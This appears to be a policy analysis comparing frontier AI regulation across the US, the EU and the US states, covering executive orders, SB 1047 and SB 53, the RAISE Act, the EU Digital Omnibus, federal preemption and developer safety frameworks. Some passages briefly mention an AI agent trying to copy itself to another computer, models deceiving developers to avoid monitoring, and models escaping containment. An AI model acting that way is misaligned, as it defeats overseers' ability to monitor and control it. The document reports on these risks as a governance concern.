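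Motives may not settle the matter either. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both favoured laws against Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the laws helped their business. Anthropic could likewise be sincere about the danger and still profit from the rules. It delayed work on its next model by six weeks, which is some evidence of sincerity, though a company facing new laws also gains from looking responsible. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei's first essay in September that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. Karpf's objection, which holds even if Amodei is sincere, was to letting the company that was winning the race and preparing to go public decide how the race should be run.

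A company's private requests to lawmakers are better evidence. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). To do so, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the court would not defer to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer. Evaluators could certify themselves. The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, and the department could not set its own safety standards.

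Hashim thought the draft much weaker overall than a rival bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, though better on company security and on models that escape containment. The draft's rules for evaluators repeat the problem with rating agencies before the financial crisis. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which favours licensed private regulators, warned that regulators selling their services to AI companies might help those companies cheat.

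This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's reading. A company that wanted to price out its rivals would make audits expensive, but audits by self-certified evaluators would probably be cheap for everyone. The draft fits much better with what most of Wei's interviewees worried about, and with those researchers' observation that companies that support AI regulation in public often support it less in private.

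Anthropic disputes that conclusion. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft put the company's existing policy proposals into legislative language, and that the newer ideas about pacing were not ready for that. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that a company circulating a bill is showing what it is asking for. Hashim reports that Cimino also conceded that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough".

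OpenAI's proposals, like Anthropic's, are firmest where they suit the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan for federal legislation described preemption of state rules in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that would have to replace those rules.

Neither kind of capture has occurred through Amodei's proposal, because Congress has not passed it. Sacks is making a prediction, and so are critics who expect Anthropic to settle for a weak law. Legislators could gather evidence on both predictions by changing the bill and watching how the company responds. If the government paid for smaller developers' audits, the safety benefits would remain but most of the barrier to competitors would disappear, so a company that wanted the barrier would lose interest. If legislators required licensed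 evaluators and let a regulator block a model without first winning in court, a company that wanted weak rules would object.

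## Legislative histories: AI rules repealed, narrowed or delayed

Amodei's plan has not become law. Several earlier AI rules got further, but governments then repealed, narrowed or postponed them. Comparing the texts before and after each change shows fairly precisely what it removed, though not always why.

### Executive Order 14110 and what replaced it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing very large AI models or intended to (Federal Register, 2023). These companies had to describe their current and planned training, their protection of the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and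 computing power. Until the department set its own criteria, the model reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The section gave the government information but no power to stop a release. Until official testing guidance existed, a company had to report only the tests it had chosen to run. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the main reporting threshold, so the duty covered few if any models then on sale and was mostly a way to get early notice of larger ones.

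Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, along with dozens of other Biden orders. His party's platform had promised to repeal it. Some critics also thought it stretched the law. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, pointed out that the reporting duties relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about national defence. This was a good reason to ask Congress for a proper statute, but Trump did not replace the duties.

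Some testing continued under agreements described in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), through which Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover other frontier developers or require anyone to publish the results.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order of his own on frontier models, Executive Order 14409. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text, which differs from Biden's in almost every respect:

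| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| How a model qualifies | Computing power used in training | Hacking ability, on a classified test |
| Main risks | Biological weapons, hacking, manipulation, self-replication | Hacking |
| What the government receives | Reports and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |

The new order goes further in one way, because officials can test a model themselves instead of reading the developer's account. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treated the order as a sharp change of direction. But the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow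 or the review is too short to find the risks.

An earlier draft of the order was stronger. It allowed up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump cancelled the signing in May. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" (quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*). The postponement reportedly followed calls from David Sacks and technology executives, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The two explanations are compatible, because the callers may have talked about China.

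It is also hard to tell how much protection the new scheme provides. The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but would not disclose the contents or say when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). At the end of that month, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Trump. It covers independent audits and internal controls, and also includes oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, nevertheless describes the result as continued self-regulation. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation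 of American Scientists, 2026) argued that the public needs verifiable evidence and shouldn't have to rely on faith in institutions.

The government still used some compulsion. About ten days after the June order, it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic disabled both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restriction, saying it could help America's adversaries (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models*). Biden's order gave officials no power that drastic, but it set out in advance which companies had to do what, whereas the export controls were imposed on one developer after it had built its models.

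The revocation is therefore a clear case of erosion. It ended a compulsory duty, and nearly two years later the federal government had voluntary access, a voluntary accord and an occasional emergency measure in its place.

### California and New York

California's legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers would also have had to keep the ability to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, get an outside audit every year.

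Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, so it could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. He also said it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which was also by Senator Scott Wiener.

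New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and they passed the new version in early 2026. The rewritten law borrows heavily from SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test of who must comply | Over $100 million to train one model | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
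| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

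All four texts also use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The biggest loss is the ban on dangerous releases. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided that a developer took an unreasonable risk even if the developer had followed its own safety plan. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the plan it publishes, but the developer decides what the plan says. SB 53 also has smaller fines, at most $1 million per violation. For a model that took $1 billion of computation to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $100 million, though only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

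SB 53 still requires large developers to publish their frameworks, report on the risks of new models when they release them, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. No American state required any of this before 2026.

Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it targeted models by size, but SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and added one for revenue, which excludes small companies even more firmly. SB 53 dropped the ban on releases, the audits and the heavy fines, so the burden of the duties was probably a larger obstacle than Newsom's veto message suggested. He could reasonably reply that a crude threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are light.

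SB 53 took California from no law on catastrophic AI risk to a modest one. This was not erosion, because SB 1047 was vetoed and never protected anyone, and the veto may have made the compromise possible. New York's history is closer to erosion because Hochul signed the stronger text before the legislature replaced it. But she signed it only on the understanding that the legislature would replace it, so the stronger version was never really going to operate. Matching California also gave New York a respectable reason to change its text, although it kept its own faster deadline for reporting incidents. A federal law could still override both states' laws. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, noted in June that a draft bill in Congress would temporarily suspend some state AI laws.

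### The EU's liability proposal

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm involving someone's fault. It would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault led to a system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. This would have eased the problem of many hands for victims, who often can't see how a system works.

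The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Commission prepares its yearly work programme well in advance, so JD Vance's speech to the Paris summit that same day can't have caused the decision. Earlier American pressure or the EU's own worries about competitiveness may have contributed.

Withdrawing the proposal took no existing right from victims, and they will gain one under a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply by 9 December 2026. Manufacturers will have to pay for injuries, damaged property and lost data caused by defective products, including software, and victims won't have to prove fault. The directive won't help someone whom a hiring system rejected because of their race, though the withdrawn proposal might have.

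### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act was already law when the EU amended it, so this case is a better test of erosion. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

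The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties but left much of the Act alone:

| Part of the AI Act | Earlier rule | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | From August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Same dates |
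| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Tools that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Staff's understanding of AI | Ensure a sufficient level, as far as possible | Take measures to support it |

The new ban is the ninth on the list in the European Commission's *AI Act*; the other eight have applied since February 2025. The Omnibus also gave the EU's AI Office clearer powers over systems built on a company's own general-purpose model. Providers that decide their system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it, but on a shorter form. The Omnibus weakened the rules on general-purpose models in one small way, by ending the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a kind of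 secondary law.

The Omnibus moved most of the AI duties for machinery to a separate law on machines. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into that law by August 2028. The change will amount to a removal if those requirements are weak or late, and otherwise to a relocation like those in Zhu's study of safety frameworks.

Some products will remain exempt from the high-risk duties even after the delay ends. The duties generally don't apply to a design that was on the market before they started, unless its maker later changes it significantly. Suppose a company launches a tool in October 2027 for sorting job applications. Under the old timetable, it would have had to comply from the first sale. Now it can keep selling the same design after December 2027 without meeting the duties. Companies update software often, so how long such exemptions last will depend largely on what regulators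 count as a significant change.

### Whether missing standards explain the delay

The regulation attributes the postponement to late technical standards and late national authorities. Standards turn general duties, such as managing risk, into steps a company can follow and an inspector can check. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had asked for standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard only in October 2026, and the rest were still unfinished.

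The length of the delay also looks plausible, since sixteen months is not much time to finish the remaining standards and let companies apply them. The Commission originally wanted the duties to start once it judged the standards ready, or on the later dates at the latest. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final text fixed the dates instead. That gives companies certainty, but the duties can't start sooner if the standards are ready early.

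However, a delay can be avoided even without standards. No standards exist for general-purpose models either, and the Commission has not requested any, but the duties for those models began on time because developers could use a code of practice. A code was easier to write for a few dozen developers, though, than for every company that makes high-risk AI, from banks to lift manufacturers.

The regulation cites the burden on smaller companies as the reason for softening the duty on staff knowledge, a change unrelated to standards. The European Commission had introduced the package as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness and lighten regulation. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and gave Brussels more time. This criticism, that the EU failed to correct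 a badly designed law, is almost the opposite of the complaint that it gave away too much.

### The argument from rivalry with China

Politicians who want lighter rules often argue that the leading country in AI will gain a large military and economic advantage, that safety rules slow developers down, and that China will not slow down. They conclude that a country that regulates risks handing the lead to an authoritarian rival, which could be worse for everyone than the risks the rules would have reduced. The argument is serious, and people who worry a great deal about AI safety, including Amodei, accept parts of it.

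Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls giving up oversight for this reason the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even by the standard of national security. It relies on three assumptions:

- **A lead will last.** Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly. The gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months.
- **Rules slow innovation a lot.** Clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, according to Abiri, who credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD.
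- **Speed makes a country safer overall.** Abiri argues that unregulated AI would help adversaries spread disinformation, put biological weapons within reach of more people, and eventually lead developers to deploy systems they can't control.

If each country drops its rules because it fears the other, both end up less safe, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

The reply to the first assumption is weaker than it looks. The percentages come from a leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, and models with similar scores can differ widely in their ability to hack or design weapons. A short lead might also be decisive if the leader could use its AI to build the next model much faster. The car example shows that some rules help some companies, but Tesla and BYD also received generous public support, and an emissions standard is different from a test that delays every product.

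Abiri's argument is much more convincing when applied to the particular rules that governments dropped. Order 14110 asked companies for reports, which took staff time but didn't delay releases, so revoking it probably added little to an American lead. A 90-day review would have been a greater burden, though the scheme was voluntary. The rivalry argument is strongest against rules that can block a frontier model or delay it for months, and neither California nor the federal government had adopted such a rule. China also regulates AI, so a United States with AI rules would not be competing against a country that has none.

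### What these histories can prove about cause

The order of events can rule out some explanations. A change of government explains the end of Executive Order 14110 well, but it can't explain the different outcomes in California, where the same governor vetoed one AI bill and later signed another.

The details of the Omnibus also suggest that rivalry with China was not the main reason for it. That rivalry is most intense in general-purpose models, but the EU left the dates for those models unchanged and postponed the rules for hiring tools and lifts. Lobbying doesn't fully explain these choices either. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that also covered general-purpose models. They got sixteen months on one part of the rules and no pause for general-purpose models. This evidence doesn't rule out rivalry or lobbying, because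 the duties on general-purpose models had already begun when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and it is easier to postpone a rule than to suspend one.

Late standards and companies' lobbying over cost may each have been enough to make the Commission postpone the high-risk duties. We can't tell from this one case, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the Omnibus without lobbyists or with standards that arrived on time. The two causes also overlap, since company employees do much of the work on the committees that write the standards.

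A second delay to the EU's high-risk duties would be more informative than the first if the standards are ready by late 2027, because the EU could no longer cite unfinished standards as the reason.

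## Comparing jurisdictions: divergent rules and the fight over preemption

The EU, California, South Korea and China have different binding rules for developers of advanced AI, and most governments have none. Companies dislike this fragmentation because they have to follow several sets of rules, while safety advocates worry more about the places that have no rules. A single national law could satisfy both groups, but it could also satisfy only the companies.

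### Four harms that people blame on fragmentation

The most obvious harm is a gap, meaning a danger or developer that no rule covers. If a company trains a model in a country without AI rules and uses it only internally, perhaps no government has a right to be told about it. Companies may also move to places with lighter rules, and governments may then weaken their own rules to keep companies from leaving.

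Companies complain most about duplicated compliance costs. Some duplication adds little expense, because a developer can meet both New York's and California's deadlines by reporting every serious incident within 72 hours and threats to life within 24. Contradictory rules would cost much more, for instance if one state required a developer to publish its test results and another required it to keep them secret.

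Finally, nobody may see all the evidence. Suppose five regulators each receive one report of an AI agent that tried to copy itself to another computer. Each might treat its report as a curiosity, though anyone who saw all five would be alarmed.

A single rulebook removes duplicated costs almost regardless of what it requires. It closes a gap only if it imposes a duty there, and it stops companies from moving only if it applies everywhere they might go. Governments could combine their information without a common rulebook by sending their reports to a shared office.

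### Competition that weakens rules and competition that spreads them

In 1933 the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis described American states' competition for company registration fees as a race "not of diligence, but of laxity". New Jersey led at first, but it tightened its law in 1913 and lost the business to Delaware. Governments that want AI companies' jobs and taxes could also compete by loosening their rules.

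Such a race to the bottom requires companies that can move cheaply and escape the rule by moving, and governments that would rather have the company than the rule. The law professor Roberta Romano argued that competition between states can improve company law, because investors pay less for shares in a company whose state lets managers cheat them. Her argument applies poorly to catastrophic AI risk, because most of the people in danger have bought nothing from the developer and so can't respond by paying less.

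In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel described the opposite of a race to the bottom, which he called the California effect. Congress barred states from setting their own emission limits for new cars in 1967 but made an exception for California, which already had them. In 1977 it let other states copy California's limits. Carmakers had to meet the limits to sell cars in California, wherever they built them, and national standards later moved toward California's. But the exception always depended on the federal government. In 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled several of California's permissions to set its own limits, and California sued.

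Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, identified a similar "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide. It requires a large market, officials able to enforce the rules, and a political preference for strict ones. The rules must also target something that can't move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it impractical to make a separate version for each market.

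AI may fail that last condition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews arguments on both sides. Christoph points out that European privacy law forced companies to rebuild their data systems, and once they had, keeping weaker protections in other countries saved them nothing. But a developer can sell the same AI model everywhere and write the full risk documents only for Europe. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so companies that sign the code will in effect follow it everywhere.

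Both can be right about different rules. It is easy to confine a risk report to one market but hard to confine a change to a model's training. Restrictions on a chatbot's answers fall in between. A developer that runs the chatbot on its own servers can apply them according to the user's country, but it loses that option once people can download the model.

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, made a more general case for having many centres of decision-making. In the early 1970s her team compared police forces around Indianapolis and found that small suburban departments served similar neighbourhoods at least as well as the big city force, though crime laboratories worked better on a large scale. She later argued that nobody should wait for a global climate treaty, because cities, states and countries could meanwhile act, learn from one another and build trust. She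 admitted that factories might move to places with weaker rules and that some governments would let others do the work.

Testing a frontier model for hacking ability resembles the work of a crime laboratory. It takes rare experts and a lot of computing power, and fifty states would struggle to do it well. Checking how a hospital uses a chatbot is more like police patrol. Ostrom's findings therefore support central testing and local supervision of use, provided that local authorities can act on what they find.

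### Rules in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues asked what governments have done about general-purpose AI in places where no frontier developer is headquartered. They chose nineteen jurisdictions, from Kenya to France, and added the EU as the twentieth. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched official texts for provisions in four areas, using the same search terms for each jurisdiction. They recorded a provision as absent only after finishing the search and showing the results to an outside expert. They left out defence, court rulings and companies' voluntary promises.

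The search produced 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, containing 382 relevant provisions.

| Area | Jurisdictions with a provision | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing systemic risk | 16 | Fewer than a quarter of provisions require anyone to send the result to a named authority |
| Testing models and checking claims | 16 or 17 | Only 6 of 136 provisions are binding |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | 18 | 56% of prohibitions don't specify who would notice a breach |
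| Reporting serious incidents | 12, two of them only through EU law | 19 of 27 provisions set no consequence for failing to report |

(The uncertain count is due to Taiwan, which has a testing provision in the study's summary table but not in its text.)

These totals overstate how much regulation is in force, because Chile and Nigeria have only bills that their legislatures haven't passed. Only 22% of the provisions are binding law, and more than half of those are from the EU and Brazil. Only the EU legally requires model providers to report serious incidents. The study's abstract lists only the EU as legally requiring developers to carry out testing, but the main text also lists South Korea.

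Most public bodies created for AI have no enforcement powers. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 public bodies with some role in AI, 31 of them created specifically for it. Only four of the 31 have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates and a Kenyan office that has only been proposed in a bill. By the study's percentages, about 65 of the 113 older bodies have such powers, but their authority is over banks, websites or hospitals, and seldom over AI developers.

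Britain's AI Security Institute can find a dangerous ability in a model but can't order the developer to remove it. Britain also has twelve binding provisions that bear on general-purpose AI, but all are in laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on model developers.

The study also found the lack of overview described above. Each reporting duty covers only one company's or public body's own affairs, and no institution is responsible for combining reports across developers. A bank supervisor may learn that a model failed at three banks but not that it also failed at two hospitals.

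Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that legal texts can mislead about practice. A Japanese expert told them that companies in Japan understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", although the sample includes no binding Japanese law. The researchers also based their four areas partly on EU law, which makes the EU look more complete. And they chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages don't represent jurisdictions worldwide.

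Whether the gaps matter depends on the Brussels effect. An expert who reviewed the Swiss entry said Switzerland lacks rules because it relies on the EU's AI Act to reach companies there. This makes sense if the Act leads developers to make their models safer everywhere, but if they change only the paperwork they file in Brussels, the gap suggested by Switzerland's sparse entry is real. Switzerland's position is also a mild version of the volunteer's dilemma, with the EU as the volunteer.

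### Whether developers move, withhold products or sign selectively

Uber's self-driving car tests are the clearest case of a company moving to escape an AI rule. In December 2016 California cancelled the registrations of Uber's test cars because Uber had refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and the governor suspended the tests. Uber could avoid California's rule by moving because the permit was required only for testing on California's roads.

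Frontier developers gain less by moving. OpenAI warned in August 2024 that SB 1047 could drive companies out of California, and the bill's sponsor replied that it would cover any company doing business in the state. The lighter SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still have their headquarters in California. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which is based in Texas, but Elon Musk announced SpaceX's move in 2024 over a California law on schoolchildren's gender identity. This suggests that modest rules don't drive developers away, but it is weak evidence about a rule that could block a model, since no developer has faced one in California.

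Companies have more often kept products out of a strict market. In 2024 Meta withheld Llama models that could process images from the EU, and Apple delayed several AI features there until 2025. Meta's dispute was mainly about privacy law and Apple's about competition law, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun. Withholding a product can protect Europeans from misuse of their data, but it protects them much less from a catastrophe, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen in one country endangers people in all of them.

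OpenAI responded differently to Italy's privacy regulator. It blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, then restored it with clearer notices and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. Italy's order changed the service across Europe, but the form was not for Americans, which fits Christoph's argument that companies can divide compliance by market.

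The EU's code of practice is voluntary and has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, so developers could openly choose which parts to accept. About two dozen companies were on the first list of signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

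A company that refuses the code is still bound by the AI Act and must find another way to show that it complies. But it avoids the code's specific measures, which Schwab and colleagues note are the most detailed measures for models in their sample and bind only signatories. Overlapping laws make up for part of this loss, as Ostrom might have expected. Meta, for example, can decline the European code and still have to publish a safety framework under California law.

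### Five American attempts at preemption

Because the United States has no federal law on frontier AI, state laws are the main binding American rules for frontier developers. Preemption could remove some or all of them.

| Date | Proposal | State laws affected | New federal duties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | Most laws restricting AI, for ten years | None | The Senate removed it |
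| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Laws the administration considers "onerous" | None directly | In force |
| June 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan draft | Laws on developing models, for three years | Frameworks, audits, incident reports | Revised and introduced in July |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar | Sponsor now proposes a floor |
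| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | State AI laws | Duty of care, power to block releases | No text published that month |

The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI, but not laws that made AI easier to use, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Negotiators had shortened it to five years before the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to drop it. Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce soon wanted to try again, through the annual defence bill or an executive order, according to S&P Global (2025). An ordinary bill was harder to pass than the budget bill because a minority of senators could block it with a filibuster. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* calculated that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to overcome one.

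Trump signed the order on 11 December. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) judged in May that the strategy was still incomplete.

By then the task force had challenged Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law about discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that xAI sued on 9 April and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked enforcement three days later. Legislators then advanced a narrower replacement. This counts as erosion, but the lawsuit may only have hastened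 it, since Colorado had already postponed the law, which its governor had signed with reservations. Because the state agreed so quickly to pause enforcement, it is also unclear how a contested case would end.

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center of the Debate* (2026) points out that the White House framework created no immediate obligations. In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would impose duties on large developers in exchange for preemption. Developers would have to publish frameworks, report incidents and hire a licensed outside auditor every six months.

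The draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of models, but not laws about their use. The Future of Privacy Forum expected problems at the boundary between the two. For example, a state law on chatbots for children regulates use, but if it requires a company to train the model differently, it also regulates development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the states' minimum requirements into a federal maximum.

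Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter version in July, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Capitol Releases, they narrowed the preemption in response to seven weeks of comments, and the consumer group Public Knowledge moved from opposing the draft to endorsing the bill. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson's group still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers.

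The Senate talks considered stronger federal rules in exchange for overriding state AI laws. Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could have blocked unsafe releases, subject to a challenge in court. The negotiators still disagreed about who would run the safety tests. By late September, Congress looked unlikely to act before the elections, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

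After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan published a summary that changes the FRONTIER Act's clause to "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the full text had not yet been released.

### What one national rule would replace

Suppose we score the strictness of rules from 0 to 10, with California at 6 and the other states at 0. A moratorium puts every state at 0. The effect of a federal ceiling of 4, meaning a national rule that states can't exceed, depends on where developers follow California's rule. If they follow it only in California, the ceiling seems like a good bargain, since California loses 2 and the other forty-nine states gain 4. If they follow it for every model they release, the whole country already has the benefit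 of 6, and the ceiling lowers that to 4. A federal floor of 4, which lets states set stricter rules, doesn't weaken protection in either case.

The value of a federal ceiling depends on whether the California effect is already leading companies to follow one state's stricter rules nationwide. It may not be for hiring tools, because a company can switch off a feature or add a notice state by state. But duties to publish a safety framework or report a dangerous incident concern the developer and the model as a whole, so their effects extend beyond the state that imposes them. A federal frontier law would therefore add less than a map of state laws suggests, and a weak one could remove more.

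By this measure, the June draft's ceiling was probably above the existing level on balance. The draft copied most of what California requires and added licensed auditors, which California does not require. It left out a few of California's requirements, such as reports of models that deceive their developers to avoid monitoring. Carson's objection is stronger when applied to the future. A state that discovered a new danger in how developers train models could not have passed a law against it for three years, and Congress might not have acted in its place.

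If a federal agency neglects a state-level problem today, California's attorney general can still act. The June draft kept that protection by letting state attorneys general seek court orders. A national rule without it would depend on one administration's willingness to enforce, and the current administration revoked the last federal reporting requirement on its first day.

To argue for uniform rules, the industry relies heavily on an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore includes very little about what companies spend to comply with several laws, which is the cost that fragmentation duplicates. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills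 in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them, and few of those concern frontier models.

A federal floor would leave companies with some of that cost, because states could still add to its requirements. That may be reasonable if it keeps California and New York able to respond to new risks, but the industry would lose much of what it wanted from a federal law. The two sides will have to bargain again anyway, because bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Most Senate bills will still need 60 votes, and Trump can veto the result. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard. Until Congress agrees on one, the state laws stay in force and the Justice Department can keep challenging them.

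## Comparing successive texts: how developers revise their safety frameworks

California and the EU require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, but the developers write most of the content and can rewrite it. Comparing an old version with a new one shows which promises a company has changed, but other evidence is needed to tell whether the company followed either version.

### How an if-then commitment works

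Safety frameworks rely heavily on if-then commitments. The developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, thought that people who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree on such promises, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

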